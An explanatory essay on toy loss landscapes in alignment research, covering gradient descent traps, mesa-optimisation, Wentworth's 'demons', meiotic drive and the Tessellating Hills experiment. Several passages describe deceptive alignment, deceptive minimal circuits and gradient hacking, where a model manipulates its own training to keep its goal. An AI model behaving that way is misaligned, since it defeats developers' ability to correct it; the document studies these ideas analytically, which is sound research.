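# Toy optimisation landscapes for studying mesa-optimisation and proxy divergence

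## Objectives, local search and landscapes with many valleys

A toy optimisation landscape is a mathematical function short enough to write on one line. A researcher runs a search procedure on it and observes where the search ends. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, build these functions because a real neural network is too large to follow by eye. With only one or two variables, a person can plot every point the search passed through and work out why it stopped. Many toy landscapes use sine waves because a single sine term produces endless hills and valleys.

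The toy landscapes are meant to help researchers study two possible problems with trained systems. One is mesa-optimisation, in which training produces a system that itself runs a search. The other is proxy divergence, a looser term for cases where a process ends up optimising a stand-in for its target.

### The loss landscape and gradient descent

Developers train a network by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to reduce a score called the loss. The loss landscape is the loss as a function of all the parameters. *Visualizing the loss landscapes of physics-informed neural networks* (Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard, 2026) describes it as a high-dimensional surface over the space of parameters. With only two parameters, one can picture it as terrain, where each position is a pair of parameter values and the height is the loss.

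Gradient descent is the standard way of moving over this surface. At the current point it computes the slope, takes a step downhill, and repeats. For a single parameter x, a loss L and a step size s, the whole rule is

new x = x − s · L′(x)

where L′(x) is the slope at x. Nothing else enters. The height of the ground a few steps away plays no part, and this makes gradient descent an imperfect search, one that works from only part of the landscape.

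A local minimum is a point lower than everything in its immediate neighbourhood, and a global minimum is a point with nothing lower anywhere. On a smooth landscape the slope is zero at both, so the rule above gives a step of length zero at either one, and the slope alone does not distinguish them.

### A tilted sine wave, worked by hand

The simplest landscape on which this matters is

L(x) = −x + a sin x

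The first term slopes steadily down to the right. The second adds a ripple that repeats every 2π, and the parameter *a* sets its size. The function has no global minimum, because moving far enough to the right from any point always reaches a lower value.

Whether gradient descent gets there depends on a. The slope is L′(x) = −1 + a cos x, and the cosine stays between −1 and 1. If a is below 1, the slope is negative everywhere, so there is no local minimum and the search runs downhill forever. If a = 1, the slope touches zero once per period without changing sign, which gives a flat ledge rather than a valley. A search with small steps will still creep towards the ledge and never get past it. If a is above 1, the slope changes sign twice in every period, where cos x = 1/a, so each period has one local maximum and one local minimum.

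Physicists call this curve the tilted washboard potential. In *Intermediate scattering function of Brownian particles in a tilted cosine potential*, Rusch and Franosch (2026) sort its behaviour by the ratio of tilt to ripple (1/a in the notation here) and find the same three cases. They call the state with valleys "locked" and the state without them "running".

Take a = 2. The slope vanishes where cos x = 1/2, which in the first period means x = π/3 and x = 5π/3. The second derivative, −2 sin x, is negative at π/3, so that point is a hilltop, and positive at 5π/3, so that point is a valley floor. The minima therefore lie at 5π/3 plus any multiple of 2π. The heights around the first of them are:

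| Point | x | L(x) |
|---|---|---|
| Valley floor | 5π/3 ≈ 5.24 | −6.97 |
| Next hilltop to the right | 7π/3 ≈ 7.33 | −5.60 |
| Next valley floor | 11π/3 ≈ 11.52 | −13.25 |

The climb from the valley to the hilltop is 2√3 − 2π/3, or about 1.37. The valley beyond the hilltop is lower than the first by 2π, or about 6.28. For any a above 1, the climb is 2(√(a² − 1) − arccos(1/a)). After a change of units, this matches the barrier formula in *Modeling Escape from a One-Dimensional Potential Well* (2019), a physics paper on superconducting junctions. The climb is about 0.06 at a = 1.1 and about 7.06 at a = 5.

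On the a = 2 curve, gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 moves right by 0.18 from x = 2, where the slope is −1.83. The descent is steepest at x = π, where the slope is −3 and the move is 0.3. By x = 5 the slope has shrunk to −0.43 and the move to 0.04, and at x = 5.2 the move is only 0.006. At x = 5.4, just beyond the floor, the slope is +0.27, so the search would move back to the left. Every start between π/3 and 7π/3 leads to this same floor. A start at x = 0 does even worse. The slope there is +1, so the search first moves left, away from all the lower valleys, and settles at −π/3.

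Climbing 1.37 to gain 6.28 would be worthwhile, but to detect this the search would need the value of L somewhere past the hilltop, more than two units away, and the rule has no term for such a value. Kontoyiannis and Meyn (2026) make the general point in *Fast PAC Global Optimization via Restarted Langevin* that gradient methods converge quickly once they start in a good region but have no mechanism for leaving a poor one. Random noise or very long steps can carry a search over the hill, though both have drawbacks.

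### The Rastrigin function

People who design optimisation algorithms have long used functions of this kind as obstacle courses. One of the best known is the Rastrigin function, which dates from 1974. In n dimensions it is

f(x) = 10n + Σ (xᵢ² − 10 cos 2πxᵢ)

with the sum running over the n coordinates. The squared terms make a bowl, the cosines cover the bowl with ripples, and the constant 10n sets the lowest value to zero, at the origin. Unlike the tilted sine wave, then, it has a definite right answer.

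A search that follows only the slope is very unlikely to find that answer unless it starts nearby. *ZEUS* (2026), a paper on a parallel optimisation method, counts 121 local minima in two dimensions when each coordinate runs from −5.12 to 5.12, with eleven per axis, one near each whole number. The same count gives about 26 billion in ten dimensions. The bowl pulls the valleys slightly inwards from the whole numbers. Kontoyiannis and Meyn compute the first one out from the centre in one dimension at x ≈ 0.995, where the function is also about 0.995. Between this valley and the origin, the function rises to about 20.25, so a search must climb roughly 19.26 for an improvement of less than 1. They also prove that the dominant barrier stays the same height in higher dimensions, since a path to the origin can change one coordinate at a time.

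The rule from the tilted sine wave also applies here. In one dimension, the slope of the bowl at x is 2x and the ripple adds a slope of up to 20π, so the local equivalent of a is the ratio of their sizes, 10π/|x|. At x = 1 this is about 31, which means the ripple is very deep relative to the tilt. The ratio falls below 1 only when |x| exceeds 10π, or about 31.4, and beyond that distance the function has no valleys.

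Neither function represents a real network. Rowan and Murphy-Blanchard note in their review that local minima generally do not seriously hamper training, and that the reason remains somewhat mysterious. Several proofs show that, under certain assumptions, every local minimum is also a global one in networks with more parameters than the task requires, but other work has found practical problems with poor local minima. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) draws part of the explanation from an analogy with disordered magnets. The analogy suggests that in enough dimensions most flat points are saddles, where the ground rises in some directions and falls in others, and poor local minima become exponentially rare. The review cautions that the best-known proofs cover only a simplified class of networks with squared-error loss, and that some saddles in deep networks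 are themselves hard for gradient descent to leave. Still, a hill that blocks the search in one dimension may be easy to get around in a million dimensions. The tilted sine wave shows how a slope-following search gets trapped, but not how often that happens in real networks.

### An objective inside the trained system

Everything so far has involved one objective and one search, but the alignment literature is mostly concerned with trained systems that contain a search of their own. Its vocabulary comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019). *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* defines an optimiser as a system that searches internally through a set of possibilities, such as plans or outputs, for ones that score well on an objective the system explicitly represents. Gradient descent is an optimiser under this definition because it searches through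 parameter settings. A bottle cap reliably keeps water in the bottle, but it isn't an optimiser because its designer did the searching.

The outer process, usually gradient descent, is the base optimiser, and the function it minimises or maximises is the base objective. If training produces a network that is itself an optimiser, that network is a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" was proposed as the opposite of "meta", to mean a level below). The objective it uses to choose among its options is the mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective or train a model to supply it, whereas the mesa-objective is whatever objective training happened to find that performed well.

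The mesa-objective can differ from the base objective. This mismatch is an inner misalignment, and Hubinger and colleagues call the task of removing it the inner alignment problem. Outer alignment is about the gap between the base objective and what the programmers wanted. Hubinger and colleagues' toy example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which every door is red, with a reward for reaching a door. During training, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate competently to the red objects. They also describe a harder case, deceptive alignment, in which a mesa-optimiser serves the base objective during training to keep a different objective.

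These definitions depend on a system's internal structure. A system can appear to aim at an outcome, as the bottle cap does, even when nothing inside it represents or searches for that outcome. Applying the definitions to a toy therefore requires checking what its author built into it.

### Three things "proxy divergence" can mean

In a toy landscape, the phrase can refer to a search that stops away from the target of a fixed objective. Gradient descent on the tilted sine wave does this when it settles at 5π/3, and so does a run on the Rastrigin function that ends near x = 1. The valley where the search stops is a feature of the same loss function that defines the target, and the set-up contains no second objective, so it is only loosely true that the search "went for" the nearest valley instead of the lowest. The same applies to a sloping landscape published in 2020, whose hills grow as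 the search drifts sideways, although the behaviour there looks more purposeful.

It can also refer to a system with an explicit second goal. *The Inner Alignment Problem* (evhub, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), a forum version of one part of the same work, gives the example of a cleaning robot whose own objective is the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. The robot cleans well as long as the easiest dust to collect is on the floor, but near a potted plant it may vacuum up the soil. Training on results alone may fail to expose such a goal. In another example from the same post, pressing a button always lights a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else lights it, so a system that maximises button presses behaves identically to one that maximises lamplight.

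Finally, the phrase can mean a learned stand-in that is accurate in only part of its range. Suppose the target is sin x and a system learns it from samples between −0.3 and 0.3. The straight line y = x fits those samples to within 0.005. At x = 3, the line gives 3 but the true value is 0.14. A search for the highest point on the line will keep moving right without end, past the sine's peak at π/2. evhub and colleagues raise this problem for designs that pair a hard-coded search with a learned model of the base objective, because the training data do not constrain the model outside the region they cover.

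Only the last two meanings involve a goal or a model distinct from the loss. They can overlap, because a system that searches for high scores on a learned stand-in is in effect using the stand-in as its mesa-objective. The stuck search differs from both because a better search can fix it. If the search on the tilted sine wave can check the value of L one period to the right, it leaves its valley at once. In the other two cases, a better planner takes the maze agent to the red objects sooner, and a better optimiser on the straight line only ends up further from the peak.

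## How imperfect search can favour patterns that preserve themselves

In *Demons in Imperfect Search* (2020), a post on LessWrong, John Wentworth argued that a search with only local information can drift towards features of the landscape that keep hold of it, and then towards features that hold it more tightly, until it makes almost no progress on its objective. He called these features demons. By contrast, the hold of the valley that traps gradient descent on the tilted sine wave does not grow over time. Wentworth's post has no equations and relies on a fable about a rolling ball and three examples from outside computing.

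### The ball on the hill

The ball represents gradient descent with random noise added, and the hill represents a surface with many dimensions. A small bump separates the ball's path from a steep drop to one side. At first the bump hardly matters, because the noise will eventually knock the ball over it. But the bump grows taller as the ball rolls on, and the wait for a big enough knock soon exceeds the lifetime of the stars. The path then narrows, twists and flattens, and the ball moves slowly between high walls.

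The surface is fixed, so nothing builds these walls. The bump is easier to picture as a long ridge that gets higher further along. In Wentworth's explanation, the ball ends up beside such a ridge through a kind of selection. Early on, the ball passes bumps that happen to follow its path for a while. Where two bumps push it in different directions, it follows one and leaves the other. The ball is more likely to stay beside ridges that are tall or that bend away from their neighbours, so over a long run it spends more and more of its time beside such ridges.

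The fable is vague about the mechanics. One commenter asked why the demons should be weak at first and stronger deeper into their territory. Wentworth answered that he had no good mathematical description of how they arise and so did not know which features to emphasise. The post soon prompted a numerical model, DaemonicSigil's *Tessellating Hills* (2020).

Wentworth's general pattern has four parts:

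1. An optimisation process is running, in this case a variant of gradient descent.
2. Its search is imperfect. Gradient descent does not detect the drop beyond the bump.
3. Something exploits the imperfection. In the fable, high walls hide the drop.
4. In a rich enough search space, a feedback loop makes the exploitation more and more complete. Wentworth describes the result as a new optimisation process with goals quite different from the original's.

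The tilted sine wave has the first two parts and, in a loose sense of "exploits", the third. It lacks the feedback loop, so evidence for the loop has to come from the real-world examples.

### Chemistry, genes and managers

Wentworth's first example is metabolism. A chemical system tends towards states of lower free energy, roughly the energy available to do work. The search is local because the system moves by small random changes. A barrier, the activation energy of the reaction, often separates two low-energy states and can keep a system in the higher of the two for a very long time. Living things raise some barriers and lower others, which directs reactions towards some states rather than others. On Wentworth's account, the loop began when some early chemicals happened to shift barriers in ways that produced more copies of themselves.

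In the genetic example, the optimisation process is natural selection among organisms. Small random changes to the genome persist if their carriers reproduce more. Part of the sampling is random, because an organism with two variants of a gene passes only one of them to each offspring. Some variants raise their own odds of being passed on. Wentworth's feedback loop is a gene that biases its carriers towards male children, making the population more and more male until the species dies out, though only some such genes lead to extinction.

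The remaining example is a company that tries to maximise profit. People in the company suggest and try things, but they select what appeals to managers, who have limited knowledge and their own incentives. An action can therefore win approval without earning money, and managers exploit this by choosing actions that make them look good. The process reinforces itself when one of those actions changes how the company evaluates its managers and further weakens the link between looking good and making a profit.

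These examples are uneven as evidence. In chemistry and genetics the pattern makes copies of itself, so "spreading" has a clear meaning. Managers can plan, and Wentworth describes their tendency without citing a documented case. The fable involves no copying or planning. It has a single ball, and a ridge succeeds only in the sense that the ball stays beside it.

### How a demon differs from a local minimum

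Several readers doubted that the post described anything new, since a search stuck behind a hill is in a local minimum. One commenter asked how the demons' twisting paths differ from a crater-shaped pit. Wentworth replied that the important difference is how the ball got there, not the shape itself. The ball can follow at most one of several ridges that run in different directions, so the ridges in effect compete, and the one that steers the ball most effectively wins.

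This competition has lasting results only on surfaces whose features persist over distance. On such a surface, a ridge that has steered the ball well so far will tend to keep doing so, and its advantage can accumulate. If the heights at neighbouring points were unrelated, a ridge that deflected the ball would not continue further on, so following it would not affect what the ball met next. Wentworth thought that surfaces with persistent features would produce demons and noisy ones would not, but he was still confused about which quantitative properties were necessary.

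The commenter agreed, and restated the point as a difference between an ordinary search, which settles in the first big enough pit it falls into, and the fable, where something systematically favours the best ridge. This made the commenter doubt their own example, which came from EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that invented rules of thumb and scored their worth. Lenat reported in 1983 that one rule had reached a score of 999, nearly the maximum, by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of any valuable new conjecture. The commenter guessed that nothing would have displaced this rule however long the program ran, which would make it only a local optimum.

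A reader raised the objection again in March 2020, when the Alignment Newsletter, a digest of research in the field, summarised the post. The reader pointed out that ordinary local minima undergo selection too, because a search is more likely to end in a minimum that draws from a large region. This is true, but the selection happens only once, at the starting point. On the tilted sine wave with a = 2, every valley draws from a stretch exactly 2π wide, and a search that enters one valley never reaches another. Wentworth's pattern requires the outcome at one ridge to affect which ridges the ball meets later.

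Other commenters thought that existing methods already dealt with the problem. One named simulated annealing, which accepts some uphill moves and makes them rarer as the search goes on. Wentworth expected the problem in any imperfect optimiser, including simulated annealing, although it would look different depending on what the optimiser can detect. Another commenter observed that an algorithm, unlike an organism, can return to a saved checkpoint or start again from a random point. It may waste computing time, but it need not stay stuck, and it has no resources for a demon to steal. This objection is strong for a toy landscape, where a restart takes almost no computing time, but weaker where nobody notices that the search has gone wrong.

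### Whether a feedback loop is an optimiser

Wentworth's fourth part goes from a feedback loop to a whole new optimisation process. One commenter rejected that step, writing that reinforcing itself does not make a loop an optimiser, and that an explanation of demons would have to show them deliberately choosing to reinforce themselves. Microphone feedback illustrates the distinction, because the howl reinforces itself even though nothing in the circuit searches for a louder howl.

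Earlier in the thread, a reader had asked whether demons had to be intelligent. Wentworth was agnostic, and said the key point was the process that produces them. In the chemical example that process is evolution, which he called a secondary optimiser, and the demons are cells and enzymes. Evolution's objectives often oppose those of the original process, since living things conserve free energy that the chemistry would otherwise run down.

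The reply suits the chemical example, because evolution selects among variants. It doesn't settle the case of the ball, because Hubinger and colleagues define an optimiser as something that explicitly represents an objective, and a set of ridges does not represent one. Even evolution fits this definition only loosely. Hubinger and colleagues treat it as a base optimiser that produced human brains, but they call the comparison an evocative analogy and do not expect it to survive intense scrutiny.

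Demons could still cause trouble without being optimisers. The Alignment Newsletter compared them with mesa-optimisers, which training may produce because internal search helps a system do well in diverse environments. A demon needs only a self-reinforcing imperfection in the training search, so it could appear even on a narrow task where internal search brings no advantage.

### From "daemon" to "demon"

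The word had an older, narrower use. LessWrong Wiki's *Optimization daemons* traces a similar idea to a message by Wei Dai on 31 December 2003, and dates the article that defined the term to about 2016. In that article, Arbital's *Optimization daemons*, Eliezer Yudkowsky defined a daemon as an optimiser that forms when heavy optimisation pressure acts on another system. His example was humans, because natural selection shaped brains whose goals at first correlated well with reproduction but later stopped doing so reliably. Wentworth's demons need not be optimisers and can be just walls.

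The early discussion concerned very capable systems. Jessica Taylor's *Are daemons a problem for ideal agents?* (2017) describes an agent that wants to send a rocket to Neptune. The agent can think about rockets itself, or it can simulate an alien civilisation and ask for a design. The aliens may have reason to design a rocket that reaches Neptune but also serves their own values.

Paul Christiano's *Open question* made the problem more mathematical by asking whether the smallest boolean circuit that solves a given problem can be a daemon. A boolean circuit is a computation built from simple logic gates. Christiano's intuition was that the smallest one cannot be a daemon. If a circuit predicts well only because it works out each time that good predictions serve its own ends, a smaller circuit could make the same predictions without that reasoning. This is hard to prove, partly because "daemon"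 has no exact definition. A daemon could also be cryptographically scrambled, in which case no efficient procedure could turn it into the smaller circuit.

Wei Dai replied with a case that the intuition doesn't cover. The smallest circuit that does as well as a human at reproducing in some range of environments might directly pursue useful subgoals, such as tasty food and allies, and would keep pursuing them after the environment changed. Christiano agreed, and distinguished "upstream" daemons, which pursue something that leads to the target during training, from "downstream" ones, which pursue a result of success on the target, such as their own survival. His argument about skipped reasoning applies only to the downstream kind.

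Evan Hubinger's *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) then argued that even a minimal circuit can be deceptive. If the fastest way to solve some tasks is to run machine learning inside the circuit, and that learning produces a deceptive system on one of them, then some natural task has a deceptive minimal circuit. Christiano later called the argument reasonably convincing but left open whether the search for small circuits can itself cause deception or only fails to prevent it.

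Also in 2019, Hubinger and colleagues wanted to replace the term "optimization daemon" with "mesa-optimiser". They thought the old term could mislead because it came from discussions of humans and evolution and carried human connotations. They also stressed that a mesa-optimiser is a network running an optimisation process, not a subagent that emerges inside the network. Wentworth's use of "demon" revived the old name and some of the confusion. In *Old post/writing on optimization daemons?* (2021), a LessWrong reader looked for a Yudkowsky post about narrow paths between walls of high loss, but was in fact remembering one by Wentworth.

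### Meiotic drive

The genetic example, called meiotic drive, is the one biologists have studied most closely. Meiosis is the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, and normally each of an organism's two variants of a gene ends up in half of them. A meiotic driver is a stretch of DNA that gets into more than half, by disabling or outcompeting the eggs, sperm or spores that lack it. In *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive*, Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues (2026) review the known cases and argue that drive is more common than biologists once thought.

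A little arithmetic gives the feedback loop. Suppose a driver has frequency p in a population that mates at random. Parents with one copy pass it to a fraction k of their offspring, and it does its carriers no harm. Then

new p = p + (2k − 1) p (1 − p)

With a fair lottery, k is 1/2 and the driver's frequency doesn't change. With k = 0.9, a driver that starts at 1% reaches 1.8% after one generation and 94% after ten. The factor (1 − p) shrinks as the driver spreads, because the driver gains only by displacing other variants, and these become rarer.

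Real drivers do have costs, and Presgraves and colleagues describe several that never take over:

| Driver | How it gains its advantage | Strength | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ab10, a chromosome variant in maize | Gets pulled quickly towards the cell that becomes the egg | About 70–83% of offspring inherit it from a mother with one copy | Poorer seed production and pollen in plants with two copies |
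| t-haplotype in house mice | Impairs the swimming of sperm that lack it | 90–100% of offspring inherit it from a father with one copy | Death or sterility in mice with two copies |
| *Dox*, a gene on the X chromosome of a fruit fly | Disrupts sperm that carry a Y chromosome | Over 80% of offspring are daughters | A suppressor gene on another chromosome |

Suppressors arise because the bias puts most of the genome at a disadvantage. *A sex-ratio Meiotic Drive System in Drosophila simulans* explains this through recombination, the exchange of segments between paired chromosomes during meiosis, which keeps separating genes from their neighbours. For genes that recombine freely, the stable outcome is that each copy has an exactly equal chance of being passed on, so selection favours changes elsewhere in the genome that restore equal chances.

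The fruit fly's suppressor is a rearranged copy of *Dox* and produces small RNA molecules that silence the original. As a result, biologists rarely observe the biased sex ratio. Presgraves and colleagues find that suppressors elsewhere also often derive from the drivers they silence. However, extensive surveys have found no confirmed suppressor for the mouse t-haplotype, another driver, and nobody knows why.

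Some drivers also improve at exploiting the lottery, as Wentworth's fourth part requires. A driver often has two components, such as one that disables rival sperm and one that protects its own. Recombination can separate them, and may even leave the harmful component on a chromosome that is vulnerable to it. According to Presgraves and colleagues, drivers in maize, flies, mice and fungi have each acquired inversions, flipped stretches of chromosome that prevent recombination and keep the components together. However, selection works less well on DNA that does not recombine, so harmful mutations accumulate there.

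A permanent arms race is only one possible outcome. Some drivers settle at an intermediate frequency, while suppression silences others. A driver that spreads to every member of the species has no competing variants left, and it decays unless it acquires a new way to bias inheritance.

The extinction in Wentworth's example requires a driver on the Y chromosome. A commenter objected that selection against a gene for male children should grow as males become common, which is correct for most genes. Every child has one father and one mother, so if males outnumber females three to one, the average male has a third as many children as the average female. A gene that turns daughters into sons therefore puts its copies in the sex that has fewer children. The commenter then found that a gene on the Y chromosome is the exception. Only sons inherit it, so more sons always means more copies.

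*Intrinsically weak sex chromosome drive through sequential asymmetric meiosis* repeats a calculation by the biologist W. D. Hamilton for the extreme case, in which a sex chromosome reaches every offspring. The population grows briefly and then dies out. Weaker drive, suppressors and harm to the carriers can all prevent this. Presgraves and colleagues report that driving Y chromosomes arose in at least five rodent lineages, where an altered X chromosome counters them by making animals with a Y develop as females.

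### Two ways a network might resist training

In 2025, Holly Elmore, who trained as an evolutionary biologist, published a comparison between meiotic drive and gradient hacking, based on notes she wrote in 2022. In gradient hacking, a model influences how gradient descent updates it in a way that benefits its own objective. Elmore labelled the comparison speculation and distinguished two forms.

In one form, training produces a mesa-optimiser that learns that further updates might change its goal and adjusts its performance to control those updates. Elmore's closest biological parallel is cancer, in which a line of cells resists the body's controls. In the other form, some circuits in the network persist only because they resist being rewritten. Elmore compares this second form to meiotic drive, and it is closer to Wentworth's demons because it requires no plan. She expects it mainly where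 updates do not reach part of the model, or where disturbing a circuit would raise the loss, though some researchers argue that gradient descent rules out such circuits.

She also suggested that such circuits might evolve more elaborate defences. This suggestion goes further, because genes evolve through many copies in a population, whereas ordinary training changes a single network.

The biggest difference she named is recombination. It breaks up groups of genes that could otherwise persist at the expense of the rest of the genome, so in the long run a gene does best by contributing to a healthy organism. Gradient descent has no direct counterpart to this protection. It also does not pass on a random half of a network's parameters, so it lacks the lottery that drivers exploit. One commenter proposed dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training, as a partial equivalent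 of recombination. Dropout would disrupt a circuit whose parts depend on one another, but it might also favour circuits with redundancy.

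## A sloping landscape with hills that grow sideways

*Tessellating Hills* turns Wentworth's fable into a one-line loss function and runs a noisy form of gradient descent on it. In the one run it reports, the search moves steadily towards its target for the first half, then veers sideways and stops.

The function has 17 variables. One of them, x₀, measures progress towards the target. The other sixteen, x₁ to x₁₆, are side coordinates, and moving along them brings the search no further forward. The loss is

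L(x) = −x₀ + ε Σ xⱼ splotchⱼ(x)

where x stands for all 17 variables together, ε is a small constant, and the sum runs over j from 1 to 16.

### The slope, the hills and the factor that strengthens them

The term −x₀ is the same steady slope as in the tilted sine wave. It lowers the loss by 1 for each unit increase in x₀, however far the search has already gone. The goal is therefore to get as far along x₀ as possible, with no particular point to reach.

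A splotch is a random pattern of hills and hollows. The landscape has sixteen of them, one per side coordinate, and each is the sum of five waves of the form

s sin(θ) + c cos(θ), with θ = k₀x₀ + k₁x₁ + … + k₁₆x₁₆

The numbers k₀ to k₁₆, called wavenumbers, set how quickly the wave rises and falls in each direction, and so which way its ridges run. The coefficients s and c set its height and where its crests fall. Because the wavenumbers are whole numbers, every pattern repeats after 2π in any of the 17 directions. Each pattern also fills the whole space, so splotch₇ can vary along x₀ or x₃ as much as along x₇.

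The factor x₇ in front of splotch₇ ties it to axis 7. The pattern is absent where x₇ is zero, and its hills are ten times as high where x₇ is 10 as where x₇ is 1. If x₇ is negative, hills and hollows swap places, but the pattern still grows with distance from zero. The constant ε keeps this growth slow, so any small region looks like one set of hills repeated, but the mixture changes over longer distances. *Tessellating Hills* gives the example of travelling 20π along x₇, which is ten repeats of the pattern, after which splotch₇ makes up a larger share of the hills.

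This factor lets a pattern strengthen itself. Suppose splotch₇ contains the wave sin(x₀ − x₇), and x₇ is already slightly positive. The troughs of this wave run diagonally, so as the slope pushes the search along x₀ inside one of them, x₇ rises too, which makes the trough deeper.

### Settings for rebuilding the landscape

DaemonicSigil, in *All of DaemonicSigil's Comments + Replies*, offered the code to anyone who wanted to reproduce the result or experiment with it. It uses these settings:

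| Setting | Value |
|---|---|
| Side coordinates | 16 |
| Waves per splotch | 5 |
| Wavenumbers | Whole numbers from −2 to 2, all equally likely |
| Coefficients s and c | Random draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 |
| ε | 0.0025 |
| Step size | 0.2 |
| Number of steps | 5,000 |
| Starting point | All 17 variables at zero |
| Random seed | 1729 |

The sixteen patterns contain 80 waves in all, and each wave needs 17 wavenumbers and two coefficients, so the program draws 1,520 random numbers to build the landscape. It draws them once, before the search begins, and the landscape then stays fixed. As in Wentworth's fable, the hills seem to grow only because the search moves to places where they are higher.

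With these settings, a splotch's value at a random point is typically about 2.2 above or below zero. Its lowest possible value, where all five of its waves bottom out together, averages about −6.3.

### An update rule with steps of fixed length

*Tessellating Hills* describes its method as ordinary gradient descent with a constant step size and a bit of random noise. The code departs from the textbook rule in a way that matters. Write g for the gradient, the list of the 17 slopes at the current point, and |g| for its length, the square root of the sum of their squares. Each step is then

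new x = x − 0.2 (g/|g| + η)

where η is a list of 17 random numbers, drawn afresh at each step, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√17, or about 0.24.

Dividing g by its length leaves only its direction, so the gradient moves the search by exactly 0.2 at every step, whether the ground is steep or nearly flat. Under the textbook rule, the steps shrink as the ground flattens, which is how the search on the tilted sine wave came to rest. A search with fixed-length steps cannot come to rest this way, so it oversteps the floor and turns back.

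The rescaling also makes the 17 coordinates share a fixed amount of movement, so a steep slope along x₇ shrinks the move along x₀, which doesn't happen in textbook gradient descent. Near the start, x₀ gets almost the whole 0.2. Its move falls to 0.14 if the sideways slopes together are as steep as the slope along x₀, and to 0.06 if they are three times as steep.

The noise is more than "a bit", because the random list η has a length of about 1, the same as the rescaled gradient. On any single step, noise therefore moves the search about as far as the slope does. Over many steps the slope still matters more, because its pushes add up while the random ones mostly cancel. After 2,500 steps, a gradient that always points along x₀ will have moved the search by 500, and the noise will typically have moved it by about 10.

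### What forward and sideways movement are worth

The two kinds of movement are easy to compare because the hills repeat exactly. Moving 2π along any axis returns all sixteen splotches to their previous values. Such a move along x₀ therefore changes only the term −x₀. Along xⱼ, it changes only the weight on splotch j, so the loss changes by 2πε, or about 0.016, times the value of that splotch.

| Move of 2π | Change in loss |
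|---|---|
| Along x₀ | −6.28 |
| Along xⱼ, where splotch j has a typical value | About 0.035, up or down |
| Along xⱼ, where splotch j is at its lowest | About −0.10 |

A unit of sideways movement is worth about 1/180 as much as a unit of forward movement at a typical point, and about 1/64 as much at the best point. A search that could compare points a full period apart would always move forward.

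Within a single period, the slopes are steep far from the x₀ axis because the hills there are high, even though moving from one hill to the same spot on the next changes the loss very little. At a random point, the combined sideways slope is about 0.03 times the distance from the axis. It therefore matches the forward slope of 1 at a distance of about 32, or 8 on each side coordinate if they share the distance equally. Beyond that distance, much of the movement of a search that follows the local slope will be sideways. These figures are averages over random landscapes and random points, and the real search does not visit points at random, so they give only a rough idea of scale.

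### The run and its three phases

For roughly the first 2,500 steps, x₀ rose steadily and the side coordinates wandered more or less at random, as expected from the settings. At the starting point every hill has zero height, and the sideways slopes are typically about 0.006 each, which gives a push of about 0.001 per step. The noise moves each coordinate by about 0.05 per step, which almost completely masks the push. Noise alone would take a typical side coordinate about 2.4 away from zero by step 2,500, for a combined distance of nearly 10. At that distance, the sideways slopes together are about a third as steep as the forward slope.

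The side coordinates grew rapidly between about step 2,500 and step 4,000, though the growth slowed after about step 3,500. *Tessellating Hills* attributes this growth to a self-reinforcing combination of several splotches, a "demon" in Wentworth's sense, which drew on the large slope along x₀.

From about step 4,000 the search was stuck in a local valley, and x₀ stopped advancing. The slope moves x₀ by at most 0.2 per step, so it can't have got much beyond 800 by then. Another 1,000 steps without getting stuck could have moved it up to 200 further. The hills repeat exactly, so a valley of the same shape lies 2π further along x₀, with a loss 6.28 lower. The tilted sine wave has the same gap between its neighbouring valleys.

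*Tessellating Hills* suggests that the stall probably continues indefinitely. But the run covers only the first 1,000 steps, which is weak evidence when the search is this noisy, because a lucky series of random pushes might eventually carry it out of the valley.

One reader did not see why progress along x₀ should ever stop, since the term −x₀ has the same slope everywhere. The reader guessed that the fixed step length was responsible. If the search circles the centre of a well, most of each step goes sideways, leaving little for x₀. Another commenter pointed out that the splotches seem to vary along x₀ as well, so the hills can cancel the forward slope. DaemonicSigil zoomed in on the charts, found no regular oscillation, and attributed the wobbles in the final phase to noise.

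The cancellation must be the main reason x₀ stops. Sharing a fixed step length among the coordinates can slow x₀ greatly, but each step still moves it forward as long as its slope is negative. For x₀ to stop, the slope of the hills along x₀ must reach +1. At a random point this slope is about 0.008 times the distance from the axis, so it typically reaches 1 at a distance of around 126, though unusually steep places can block x₀ much earlier. On these figures, the fixed step length starts to slow x₀ well before any valley stops it.

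The same reader asked about regularisation, a penalty that keeps parameters from growing large. Such a penalty might slow x₀ even in a version with no side coordinates, and that slowdown would be unrelated to demons. DaemonicSigil had not used regularisation.

### The parts of target and proxy

The target in this toy is a large x₀, but a group of side coordinates grows instead, along with the hill patterns they strengthen. The local slope is better described as the proxy than sideways distance is, because sideways distance doesn't track progress at all early in the run. Near the starting point, the slope points almost exactly along x₀, so following it also increases x₀. Far out to the side, following it leads to the bottom of the nearest hollow.

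Even so, the landscape has only one objective, like the tilted sine wave. Moving sideways lowers the loss locally, and the search's only failure is that it misses the far greater reduction further along x₀. If the hills are removed from the loss, nothing moves the search off the axis.

The landscape lacks much of what the mesa-optimisation literature discusses. Gradient descent adjusts its 17 variables as it would a model's parameters, but there is no model that takes inputs and produces outputs. The set-up has no training data, so it can't show a system that behaves well on familiar cases and badly on new ones. Nothing in the landscape searches through options either, so by Hubinger and colleagues' definition it contains no mesa-optimiser and no mesa-objective.

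The evidence for the three phases also comes from a single run, which started at zero. DaemonicSigil confirmed this when a reader asked whether the charts showed an average over many starting points and random landscapes. The step numbers therefore describe one landscape and one sequence of random pushes. Readers later ran variants of the code, but the original charts alone don't show how often the search stalls or how widely the timing of a stall varies. The hills contributed little to the loss, even as they took over the direction of the search. According to DaemonicSigil, their contribution is so small that turning the chart of x₀ upside down gives a good approximation to the loss over time.

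### Whether the result was built in

One commenter twice thought they had found a flaw in the function as a model of Wentworth's idea, but each time they reread the definition and saw that it already avoided the problem. They concluded that the landscape was a demonic environment. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on AI forecasting, accepted the mechanism but asked why anyone should expect to find it elsewhere.

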